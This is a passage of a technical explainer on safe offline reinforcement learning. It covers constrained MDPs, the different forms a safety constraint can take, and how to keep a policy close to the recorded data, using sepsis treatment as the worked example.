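# Safety constraint sets in safe offline reinforcement learning: definitions, guarantees and clinical use

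## What does it mean to learn a safe policy from fixed data?

Safe offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that uses records of past decisions to learn how to make a series of decisions within limits meant to prevent harm. The learner has one fixed dataset and cannot try an action to see what happens, because trials would be too expensive or, as with critically ill patients, unethical. The limits are sets of permitted decision rules, permitted situations, or actions that the records cover well enough to judge. Most of the theory concerns how to define these sets and what can be guaranteed about a decision rule that stays inside them.

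Sepsis treatment is a common test case. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. If intravenous fluids alone cannot maintain blood pressure, the patient has septic shock, and doctors add vasopressors, which raise the pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. The traditional aim is a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, but doctors still disagree about the right balance of fluid and vasopressor, and a single pressure target probably does not suit everyone. Researchers usually divide an intensive care stay into four-hour blocks. In each block a clinician sets a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor, and it may take days to see whether those were good choices.

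### The patient as a decision process

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) has a typical set-up, using data on 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. The *state*, $s$, summarises the patient's condition at the start of a four-hour block, based on 47 features such as vital signs and laboratory results. The *action*, $a$, is the pair of fluid and vasopressor doses for that block. Each dose has five levels (none, and four bands of increasing dose), which gives 25 possible actions. The *transition* function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that a patient in state $s$ who receives $a$ will be in state $s'$ a block later. A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The *behaviour policy*, $\pi_\beta$, is the unwritten policy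 followed by the doctors whose decisions the database records. A *trajectory* is one patient's sequence of states and actions, about 13 steps long on average in this cohort.

The model assumes that the state holds everything relevant to what comes next, which is a strong assumption when the state is a summary. Gottesman and colleagues grouped the patients' measurements into 100 clusters, treated each cluster as a state and learned a policy. They repeated the procedure four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on about 26% of treatment choices.

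Each step also has two numbers. The *reward*, $r(s,a)$, measures what the treatment is meant to achieve. Gottesman and colleagues set it to zero until the last step, then to +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a reward at every step, the reciprocal of the SOFA score, a standard scale of organ failure on which higher is worse. The *cost*, $c(s,a)$, measures what the treatment should avoid. For example, the cost could be 1 for every block in which blood oxygen saturation drops below 92% or urine output drops below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour, the two minimums that Yan and colleagues enforce.

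A *discount factor*, $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, shrinks whatever comes later. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an outcome 13 steps away counts for $0.95^{13}$, or about half. Adding up discounted rewards along a trajectory, and averaging over patients and over chance, gives the *value* of a policy. Costs get the same treatment:

$$V_r^{\pi}(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad V_c^{\pi}(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

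Here $\rho$ is the distribution of patients' starting states. As an example, Gottesman and colleagues calculate the value of the doctors' own policy. In their cohort 21% of patients died, so the average outcome was $0.79 \times 100 - 0.21 \times 100 = 58$, and discounting over 13 steps reduces the value to about 30.

A model with all these parts, including one or more costs with a limit on each, is a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). The basic problem is then

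$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r^{\pi}(\rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi}(\rho) \le \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the cost limit and the learner has only a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of recorded steps $(s, a, r, c, s')$. With the oxygen and urine cost above and $\gamma$ close to 1, a limit of $\kappa = 1$ allows an average of roughly one bad block per patient. It is an average, so a policy can meet it while a few patients fare much worse. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common ways of writing the safety requirement, several of them stricter.

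Keeping cost separate from reward lets the designer limit danger directly instead of subtracting points for it. Sepsis research mostly did not separate the two. Yan and colleagues point out that early studies penalised only death, and later ones used composite scores such as SOFA. Rewarding a good total score encourages healthy states, but it does not guarantee that the patient is safe at each point, and the score leaves out some useful warning signs. With a separate limit, the designer also doesn't have to decide how many points of organ function an hour of low oxygen is worth.

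### Why fixed data make the problem hard

An offline learner cannot test a policy by treating patients with it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) frames the difficulty as answering "what if" questions, because a policy can only beat the recorded behaviour by acting differently, and the learner must then predict the results of choices that the records do not show. The learner fits its estimates to the states and actions that $\pi_\beta$ produced, then relies on them for the states and actions that a new policy $\pi$ would produce. This mismatch is called *distribution shift*.

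Clinical data contain few examples of some treatments. In the records that *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* analyses, clinicians gave neither drug about 25% of the time and left out vasopressors about 85% of the time. The 20 dose combinations, out of 25, that include a vasopressor therefore share about 15% of the decisions, spread across every kind of patient.

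Estimates for rare actions will be poor, and the usual learning procedure makes matters worse, because it goes looking for the errors that flatter. Many algorithms learn a function $Q(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. They adjust it repeatedly towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The maximum runs over all actions, including those that nobody took in $s'$. Suppose all 25 doses have a true value of 30 in some state, but the estimates are off by a point or two for the common doses and by up to 20 points in either direction for the 20 rare ones. The maximum will almost certainly fall on a rare dose with an estimate near 50. The algorithm then uses that 50 in the target for the preceding state, and the error spreads back along the trajectory. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex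 Action Correction* (2025) describes the result as gross overestimation and a policy that exploits value that does not exist. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* that searching over all actions for the least hazardous one likewise leads the learner to underestimate the hazard.

Gottesman and colleagues fitted a model to their sepsis records and used it to evaluate a learned policy, but its estimates were too optimistic. On their scale, a value of about 50 already implies that every patient survives. The model's estimates reached 70, which would also require patients to leave intensive care much sooner.

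Errors also build up over time. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a case that is easier than medicine. Suppose the data include the correct action for every recorded state, and the learner copies it with an error rate of $\epsilon$ on states like those in the data. Over a trajectory of $H$ steps, the best possible guarantee on the expected number of mistakes is still $C + H^2\epsilon$, where $C$ is a constant. If the learner could run its own policy and get correct answers for the states it actually reached, the guarantee would improve to $C + H\epsilon$. The extra factor of $H$ arises because a mistake at any step can take the learner into unfamiliar states, where it may go on making mistakes for all the remaining steps. Yan and colleagues use up to 72 hours of data per patient, which is 18 blocks. At an error rate of 1%, and leaving the constant aside, $H^2\epsilon$ is about 3.2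 mistakes and $H\epsilon$ about 0.2. A real policy may do better than these worst-case figures, but they assume that the data include the correct actions, and hospital records don't identify them.

### Harmful and unknown

A treatment can be dangerous because the data show that it is harmful, or because nobody has tried it on that kind of patient and its effects are unknown. Large fluid boluses are a plausible example of the first danger. According to *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), clinicians commonly use them, often to excess, to improve blood pressure and urine output, although they may impair organ function and survival later. Hospitals have recorded many such decisions, so a learner can estimate what tends to follow. Minimal treatment of the sickest patients is an example of the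 second danger. Gottesman and colleagues found that a standard algorithm tended to recommend it, although doctors treat such patients aggressively. Many of these patients die despite aggressive treatment, and there were no records of similar patients who went untreated, so the algorithm rated the nearly untried option higher.

Most methods in the field use two constraint sets. One limits cost, to guard against known harm, and the other keeps the policy near the data, to guard against unknown risks. Keswani and colleagues write the second as a bound $D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le \epsilon$, where $D$ measures how far the learned policy's choices diverge from the clinicians' and $\epsilon$ is now a tolerance instead of an error rate. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) state the problem with the same two constraints in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement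 Learning*. Neither constraint can replace the other, because staying close to clinicians is no protection when they often do something harmful, and a cost limit is only as good as the cost estimates behind it. The second constraint also rules out treatments that would have been better but that hardly anyone has tried.

Neither constraint solves the problem of *confounding*. Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, so if the state captures severity badly, treatment will look deadly however many records there are. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, blame confounding for the bias against aggressive treatment that they found in learned sepsis policies. Gottesman and colleagues attribute a very similar pattern to missing data. Both causes could easily be at work at once, but they need different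 remedies. Restricting the policy to familiar treatments helps with gaps in the data but not with confounding. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* acknowledges this limit in its own method, which lowers the estimated value of poorly supported actions but cannot remove the bias in how doctors chose whom to treat.

Constraint sets also differ in whether they restrict policies, states or actions. A set of policies might contain every policy whose expected number of low-oxygen blocks over the whole course of treatment stays under the limit. A set of states might contain all conditions with oxygen saturation of at least 92%, and the policy then has to keep the patient within that set. A set of actions might contain every vasopressor dose up to a ceiling that is the same for all patients.

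Sets of state–action pairs are finer because they can allow a dose for one patient and forbid it for another. Komorowski and colleagues' AI Clinician uses such a set. It sorts patients into 750 states and, in each state, may only recommend doses that clinicians chose there reasonably often. The threshold for "reasonably often" determines how strict the constraint is. The system's recommendation matched more than 5% of the recorded decisions in 513 states, and at most 5% in the other 237.

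Limiting an algorithm to a few actions can also lead it to overuse them. When Gottesman and colleagues trained an algorithm that controlled only intubation, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did, apparently because it had no other way to help a deteriorating patient. The excess disappeared once they let it choose fluids and vasopressors as well.

Restricting the action at each step may not be enough either. Yan and colleagues stress that familiar actions can still lead to unfamiliar states. A moderate dose of fluid is routine, but eighteen in a row could add up to a total that no recorded patient received. Keeping a policy within the data therefore means checking the states it leads to as well as the actions it takes.

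### Counting where a policy goes

The tool for this is the *occupancy measure*, which counts how often a policy visits each state–action pair, giving later visits less weight. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, define it as

$$\nu^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \,\Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

A toy model of a patient has two states, shock and stable, and two actions, giving or withholding a vasopressor. Every patient starts in shock, and $\gamma = 0.8$. A patient in shock becomes stable by the next block with probability 0.7 on the drug and 0.2 without it. A stable patient without the drug relapses with probability 0.15. The policy gives the drug to 80% of patients in shock and to no stable patients, so the chance of leaving shock in one block is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.6$.

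Write $x$ for the discounted number of visits to shock and $y$ for visits to stable. Each is the number of patients who start there plus the discounted number who arrive from the step before:

$$x = 1 + 0.8\,(0.4x + 0.15y), \qquad y = 0.8\,(0.6x + 0.85y).$$

The solution is $x = 2$ and $y = 3$. Splitting the visits by action gives the occupancy measure:

| State and action | Discounted visits | Share of total |
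|---|---|---|
| Shock, give | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| Shock, withhold | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Stable, give | 0 | 0 |
| Stable, withhold | 3.0 | 0.60 |

The visits sum to $1/(1-\gamma) = 5$, and many papers multiply them by $1-\gamma$ to get the shares in the last column. Dividing an action's visits by the total for its state gives the probability that the policy takes that action, here $1.6/(1.6+0.4) = 0.8$. The policy's cost and reward are sums weighted by the visits. If each block in shock costs 1 and each stable block earns a reward of 1, the policy's cost is 2 and its reward is 3. A cost limit is therefore a linear inequality in $\nu$, which Chen and colleagues use to rewrite the CMDP as a linear programme. With a limit of $\kappa = 1.9$, this policy exceeds the limit, while the policy of always giving the drug in shock meets it with a cost of 1.82.

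Now suppose the records come from doctors who always gave the drug to patients in shock. The pair "shock, withhold" never occurs in the data, so the data can't reveal that its true recovery rate is 0.2. A fitted model must still assign it some rate. If the model assigns 0.95, always withholding the drug has an estimated cost of 1.48, well within the limit, and a higher estimated reward than the doctors' own rule. Its true cost is 3.33. The cost limit doesn't exclude this policy because the estimated cost is based on the wrong recovery rate. A restriction on occupancy can exclude it by ruling out any policy that visits a pair absent from the data.

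## In what ways can a safety limit be written as a constraint?

The cost limit in the basic CMDP caps an average. A designer might care more about how many patients ever reach a dangerous state, or how badly the unluckiest fare, and these concerns need different constraints. Wachi and colleagues put the common ones into a single form. A *safety constraint function*, $f$, assigns a number to each policy, and a policy is acceptable if its number is at most zero. The acceptable policies make up the *feasible policy set*:

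$$\widehat{\Pi}(f) = \{\pi \in \Pi : f(\pi) \le 0\}.$$

Here $\Pi$ is the class of policies the learner considers, and the task is to find the highest-reward policy in $\widehat{\Pi}(f)$. For the average-cost limit, $f(\pi) = V_c^{\pi}(\rho) - \kappa$. Other choices of $f$ can produce very different sets.

Two hypothetical policies show how different the ways of writing a safety limit as a constraint can be. Each policy covers 18 four-hour blocks of treatment. A block has a cost of 1 if the patient is in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Policy A gives every patient exactly one unsafe block. Policy B gives 5% of patients 18 unsafe blocks and everyone else none.

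| Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe blocks per patient: at most 1 | 1, passes | 0.9, passes |
| Patients with any unsafe block: at most 10% | 100%, fails | 5%, passes |
| Average unsafe blocks among the worst-off 10%: at most 1 | 1, passes | 9, fails |
| Unsafe blocks for any one patient: at most 1 | 1, passes | 18, fails |
| No unsafe block for anyone | fails | fails |

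Which policy is safer depends on the unsafe state. If four hours of low oxygen do little lasting damage but three days are usually fatal, policy A is better. If the unsafe state is a heart rhythm that can kill within minutes, policy B is better, because 95% of its patients never enter that state.

### Limits on averages

A limit $\kappa$ on expected total cost suits harm that adds up and from which patients can recover. Under this limit, one patient with 18 unsafe blocks counts the same as 18 patients with one each. Five of the six offline methods in the survey's table of representative algorithms use this form. Part of its appeal is that it keeps the problem a linear programme.

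The best policy may therefore have to randomise, as McMahan and Zhu (2023) point out in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose an aggressive treatment works well but breaks the limit if every patient receives it. The best permitted policy might give it to a random 60% of patients in the same condition, which would be hard to justify to patients.

Sometimes doctors can list the dangerous conditions but can't say how much worse one is than another. The designer can then limit discounted visits to a set of unsafe states:

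$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma_c^t\, \mathbb{1}(s_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{unsafe}})\Big] \le \kappa.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The safety discount $\gamma_c$ can differ from the reward discount. A low $\gamma_c$ gives little weight to unsafe blocks late in a stay, although they are no less dangerous.

A third kind of average limit applies separately to each step, requiring $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(s_t,a_t)] \le \kappa_t$ for every $t$. It prevents a policy from concentrating harm at one step. Suppose every $\kappa_t$ is 0.06. If policy A's unsafe block falls at random among the 18, the average cost at each step is 1/18, or 0.056, and A passes. If the unsafe block is always the first one, the average cost at that step is 1 and A fails. Policy B passes with an average cost of 0.05 at every step, even though the same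 5% of patients suffer throughout, because the limit still averages over patients. This form suits risks that change during a stay, such as low blood pressure in the first hours of treatment, but the designer has to choose 18 thresholds instead of one.

### Limits on the share of patients in danger

A *joint chance constraint* limits the probability that a patient ever enters an unsafe state:

$$\Pr_{\pi}\big[\, s_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t \,\big] \le \delta.$$

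A limit $\delta$ on the probability of entering an unsafe state suits harm that a single event can cause. Setting $\delta = 0.1$ allows up to one patient in ten to enter the unsafe state and does not limit how long they stay there.

Some authors use "chance constraint" for a limit on total cost instead. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) requires total discounted cost to stay within a budget with probability at least $1-\delta$. With a budget of one unsafe block and no discounting, policy A always satisfies this constraint, although it fails the joint version completely.

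Under a chance constraint, the lowest-cost policy can also give up on safety in some cases. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, illustrate this with a single decision. Doing nothing has zero cost and always ends in an unsafe state. Acting has a cost of 1 and ends safely half the time. If the required probability of safety is 25%, the lowest-cost policy acts at random in half of all cases, although acting every time would double the chance of safety. They propose minimising cost over the safe trajectories only. In their simulated delivery task, with a required success rate of 60%, this cut the average cost of successful trips from 21.8 to 19.7.

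Schmid and colleagues propose the remedy for irreversible failures, such as an aircraft crash, after which the flight's fuel use no longer matters. It would suit most sepsis limits poorly. A patient whose oxygen drops below 92% for one block can still live or die, and a learner that ignored every trajectory with such a block would ignore whether that patient survived.

Chance constraints are also harder to optimise. Averaging the occupancy measures of two policies that satisfy a chance constraint can give a policy that violates it, so the feasible set is generally not convex and linear programming no longer applies directly. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) uses dynamic programming instead, working backwards from the last step. Lu and Yi show that chance constraints need not require much more data. They add the remaining safety budget to the state, which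 lets them check many policies against the same samples. The number of samples needed to certify safety grows with the inverse square of the safety margin, so halving the margin quadruples the data needed, and they prove that this rate is unavoidable. Their method assumes that the learner can draw outcomes for any state and action on demand, which is possible with a simulator but not with a hospital database.

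### Limits on the worst-off

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost among the worst-off fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories. If $C$ is the total cost of a trajectory and $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of trajectories do not exceed, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\, du.$$

Under policy B, the worst-off 10% consists of the 5% with 18 unsafe blocks and another 5% with none, so its CVaR is 9, compared with 1 for policy A. A limit on CVaR suits harm that gets worse the longer it lasts. The designer has to choose both a limit and a fraction $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ CVaR is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the worst case. When $\alpha$ is small, the estimate also uses few records. In Gottesman and colleagues' cohort of 19,275, the worst-off 1% is about 193 patients.

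A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still far exceed it in its worst episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained five standard algorithms, all designed to limit average cost, on three simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25 per episode. The worst tenth of episodes had costs 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average, but one algorithm stayed within it, averaging 19 overall and 139 in its worst tenth of episodes. The results come from one to four training runs each, and the algorithms learned by trial and error, not from fixed data.

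On the navigation task that Tetteh and Fleming studied most closely, tightening the constraints made reward collapse before the worst tenth of outcomes met the safety limit. On simulated running and walking tasks, several methods met the same limit and still performed well. A tail limit may therefore be achievable in principle, but a given method may not find a useful policy that meets it.

The tail is also hard to estimate. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) describes an established method that assumes costs follow a bell curve, which can be wrong when costs fall into separate clusters, as Policy B's do. Policy B's CVaR is 9, but a bell curve with the same mean and spread gives about 7.8, so the method would understate the danger.

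### Limits with no exceptions

The strictest forms must hold with probability one, or *almost surely*. One version caps each patient's total cost:

$$\Pr_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t,a_t) \le \kappa\Big] = 1.$$

A limit on each patient's total cost suits cases such as a ceiling on the total fluid that any patient may receive. The policy must then track the running total. If two patients have the same vital signs but one has received two litres and the other six, their next doses have to differ. McMahan and Zhu study a closely related limit, which must hold at every moment as well as at the end, and prove that policies that don't track past cost can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. The two limits are the same when costs are never negative, because the running total cannot fall.

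Finding the best policy that stays within the budget is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. The problem includes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit in a bag of limited capacity. Each step offers an item whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost, and the budget is the bag's capacity. The problem is easier if the policy may exceed the budget slightly. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an efficient approximation method for policies that never randomise, covering both average and almost-sure limits.

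The exact threshold matters more in an almost-sure limit than in an average limit. Suppose fluid comes in one-litre doses, every patient has been receiving six, and the ceiling drops from 6 litres to 5.9. Under an almost-sure limit no patient can receive the sixth dose, whereas under an average limit only one patient in ten has to go without it. McMahan and Zhu show more generally that the best achievable reward can jump when a budget or a cost changes slightly. This is a serious problem for offline learning if the costs are estimates, because a small error can rule out a good treatment or allow a forbidden one.

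The other almost-sure version applies to every step separately: $\Pr_{\pi}[c(s_t,a_t) \le \kappa_t] = 1$ for all $t$. The threshold $\kappa_t$ can be constant, as for a minimum oxygen level, or change over time. When the cost depends on the patient's condition, this is a *state-wise constraint*. Keswani and colleagues write it as $h(s) \le 0$, where $h$ is positive in unsafe states. For oxygen saturation, $h(s)$ could be 92 minus the patient's reading. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) imposes the same requirement by setting the limit on expected cost to zero. Because costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that no trajectory with positive probability contains a violation.

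A state-wise constraint suits limits that no patient should ever cross and that treatment can enforce. The policy must meet the threshold for every patient, which is impossible if someone arrives with an oxygen saturation of 88% and the minimum is 92%. The *feasible region* is the set of states from which some policy can satisfy the constraint forever, and it is often hard to compute.

### Converting one limit into another

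Wachi and colleagues compare these forms by their feasible sets, the sets of policies that satisfy them. One kind of constraint is *transformable* into another if, for every constraint of the first kind, there is one of the second kind with the same feasible set. One constraint is a *conservative approximation* of another if its feasible set lies inside the other's. Every policy that satisfies the approximation then also satisfies the original constraint, but the approximation may exclude some policies that the original allows.

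Limits on visits to unsafe states are transformable into limits on expected total cost by setting $c = 1$ in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. Going from a total to a per-step limit takes more work. Wachi and colleagues define a remaining budget $\eta_t$, which starts at $\eta_0 = \kappa$ and changes after each step according to

$$\eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c}.$$

The total cost stays within $\kappa$ exactly when each step's cost stays within the remaining budget. With a ceiling of 6 litres and no discounting, a patient who has already had 4.5 litres can receive at most 1.5 litres in the next block. Wachi and colleagues use this to argue that per-step limits with varying thresholds can express limits on total cost, whether those must hold on average or almost surely.

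However, this equivalence holds only if the threshold for each block can depend on the policy or, in the almost-sure case, on what each patient has already received. Suppose there are two blocks and the average total cost must be at most 1. One policy may have an average cost of 1 in the first block and 0 in the second, and another may have the reverse. Fixed thresholds that allow both policies must be at least 1 in each block, so they also allow a total of 2.

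The conversion from an average to a chance constraint is the most widely used. Let $N$ be the number of steps that a patient spends in unsafe states. The *union bound* states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Applying it to the 18 blocks gives

$$\Pr[N \ge 1] \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{17} \Pr[s_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{unsafe}}] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[N].$$

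The last step holds because the expected value of a 0-or-1 variable is the probability that it equals 1. Keeping the average number of unsafe blocks at or below $\delta$ therefore guarantees that the chance constraint holds at level $\delta$. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, express this by limiting the average share of time in unsafe states to $\delta$ divided by the number of steps. For 18 blocks and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is 0.56% of blocks, or an average of 0.1 unsafe blocks per patient.

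This can be very strict. Policy B averages 0.9 unsafe blocks, nine times the limit, although only 5% of its patients ever enter an unsafe state. The sum counts each of those patients 18 times. Since nobody can have more than 18 unsafe blocks, $\mathbb{E}[N]$ is also at most $18 \Pr[N \ge 1]$, and so

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N]}{18} \;\le\; \Pr[N \ge 1] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[N].$$

Policy A is at the upper end of this range and policy B is at the lower end. A policy that averages more than 1.8 unsafe blocks must violate a 10% chance constraint, and one that averages 0.1 or less must satisfy it. Between those values, the average alone doesn't determine whether the policy satisfies the constraint. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain show that using the strict version reduces reward by at most $\lambda\delta(H-1)/H$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $\lambda$ measures how much reward the learner would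 gain from loosening the limit. The strict version therefore loses little reward when safety is easy to achieve, but may lose a lot when it isn't.

The union bound is exact if each patient can incur the cost only once. To ensure this, the designer can add a yes-or-no marker to the state that records whether the patient has already been unsafe, and count a cost only the first time this happens. Schmid and colleagues mention this method. The expected cost then equals the probability of ever being unsafe. The drawback for an offline learner is less data per state. The AI Clinician's 750 states would become up to 1,500, with the same records divided among them. The marker also lets a policy treat patients differently after an unsafe block, which makes it possible for the policy to give up on them.

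Discounting weakens the guarantee. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) calculate by how much. They take the limit that guarantees a chance constraint of $\delta$ without discounting, and apply the same discount to the costs and to the allowance for each step. Over 18 steps with $\delta = 0.1$, a discount factor of 0.99 raises the guaranteed bound from 10% to 10.9%, and 0.95 raises it to 16%, because late violations count for less in the discounted total. In the 0.95 case, dividing the allowance by 1.6 restores the 10% guarantee but makes the limit stricter. Mestres and colleagues still found that discounting worked better when they trained robots.

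### Safety first, reward second

A *lexicographic* ordering ranks objectives by importance, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before considering the second. The learner finds the policies with the lowest cost, then picks the one among them with the highest reward. Several costs can also be ranked. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that must first avoid collisions, then obey traffic rules, then save fuel or keep passengers comfortable. A designer of sepsis treatment could rank oxygen above urine output.

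Strict ordering avoids the problem of an impossible threshold, because some policy always has the lowest cost, even if that cost is high. But a designer who uses it accepts that no gain in a lower-ranked objective can justify any loss in a higher-ranked one. For example, if one policy averages 0.90 unsafe blocks with 80% survival and another averages 0.89 with 70% survival, strict ordering selects the second.

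Yang and colleagues soften this in their offline method. Their definition has the learner first minimise cost while staying close to the behaviour policy, then maximise reward among all policies whose expected cost is at most $\kappa$. The second stage has the same feasible set as an ordinary average-cost limit with the same closeness requirement, so the ordering mainly affects training. The method trains a single neural network to reduce cost, then adjusts it for reward, with a penalty to keep it from losing what it learned about safety.

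A designer who can't settle on a threshold could train one policy that works for many. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that most offline methods produce a policy tied to one preset limit and must retrain it for a new one. Their policy takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs, which the user can change after training. How reliably the policy meets these targets depends on the recorded data. The bound on the gap between what the user requests and what the policy delivers grows in proportion to $1/p + 2$, where $p$ is the smallest share of recorded trajectories that achieved the requested combination. Requesting a combination that 1% of the records achieved, instead of 10%, makes the bound 8.5 times larger.

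## How can the data themselves limit what a policy may do?

The limits in the previous section all depend on estimated costs, so most offline methods also keep the policy near the data. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still describes this as a common strategy. "Near" can refer to the policy's action probabilities, the set of actions it may use, or how often it visits each state–action pair.

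### Staying near the clinicians' choices

The first section's bound on how far the policy's choices diverge from the clinicians' is a *divergence constraint*. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$ is zero if the policy copies the clinicians and infinite if the policy ever takes an action that they never take. The order of the two policies matters because $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta \,\|\, \pi)$ is infinite if the policy drops any treatment that clinicians sometimes use. A limit on this reversed divergence would keep every recorded treatment in use, including harmful ones.

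A *support constraint* instead allows any action whose probability under the behaviour policy exceeds a threshold, $\{a : \pi_\beta(a \mid s) > \epsilon\}$. The AI Clinician's rule of recommending only reasonably common doses is of this kind. A *sample constraint* allows every action that the dataset contains for that state, $\{a : (s,a) \in \mathcal{D}\}$, however rare. A *visit-ratio constraint* compares occupancy measures. If $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the share of the policy's discounted visits that go to a pair and $d^{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)$ is the pair's share of the data, it requires

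$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)} \le C \quad \text{for every } (s,a).$$

In one example, clinicians gave 65% of patients in the same state a low vasopressor dose, 25% a medium dose, 8% a high dose and 2% no vasopressor. Nobody received a very high dose. The table lists the largest share of these patients to whom a policy could give each dose.

| Dose | Clinicians | KL divergence at most 0.5 | Support above 5% | Any recorded action | Visit ratio at most 4 |
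|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 25% | 73% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| High | 8% | 45% | 100% | 100% | 32% |
| None | 2% | 27% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Very high | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the high dose is best, the support constraint lets every patient have it, while the divergence constraint allows it for at most 45%. The divergence constraint lets the policy leave 27% of patients untreated, which the support constraint forbids. Only the sample constraint would let the policy leave all of them untreated, possibly based on only a few records. The last column assumes that the policy brings patients into this state as often as the clinicians did. If it brings in half as many, it is allowed to give 64% of them the high dose.

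The divergence constraint works badly when the clinicians' usual choice is poor. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that it can trap the policy in common but low-quality actions. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a policy with a KL divergence of at most $2\epsilon$ can beat the behaviour policy by no more than $2R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest one-step reward. This bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it exceeds the highest value any policy could reach unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.0006.

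Support and sample constraints usually act on the learning target, restricting the maximum in $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ to permitted actions so that a rare dose with a far too high estimate can't set the target. A support constraint requires an estimate of the clinicians' unwritten policy, which is hard to get when measurements and doses vary continuously. A sample constraint needs no such estimate, but it excludes doses even slightly different from the recorded ones.

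Mao and colleagues propose a compromise that allows any action within a set distance of a recorded one. They prove that these neighbourhoods approximate the behaviour policy's support if there are enough records for the state. With two drugs, halving the distance takes at least four times as many records. Their algorithm also widens the neighbourhood around actions that did badly and narrows it around actions that did well. This worked well on simulated robot tasks, but with patients it would give the policy the most freedom around the treatments with the worst results. Their proof that the policy stays near familiar states assumes that a small change in action has a correspondingly small effect on what happens next.

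Other methods penalise unfamiliar actions without forbidding them. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022) describes conservative Q-learning as lowering the estimated values of actions that look unusually good and raising those of recorded actions.

### Familiar actions can lead to unfamiliar states

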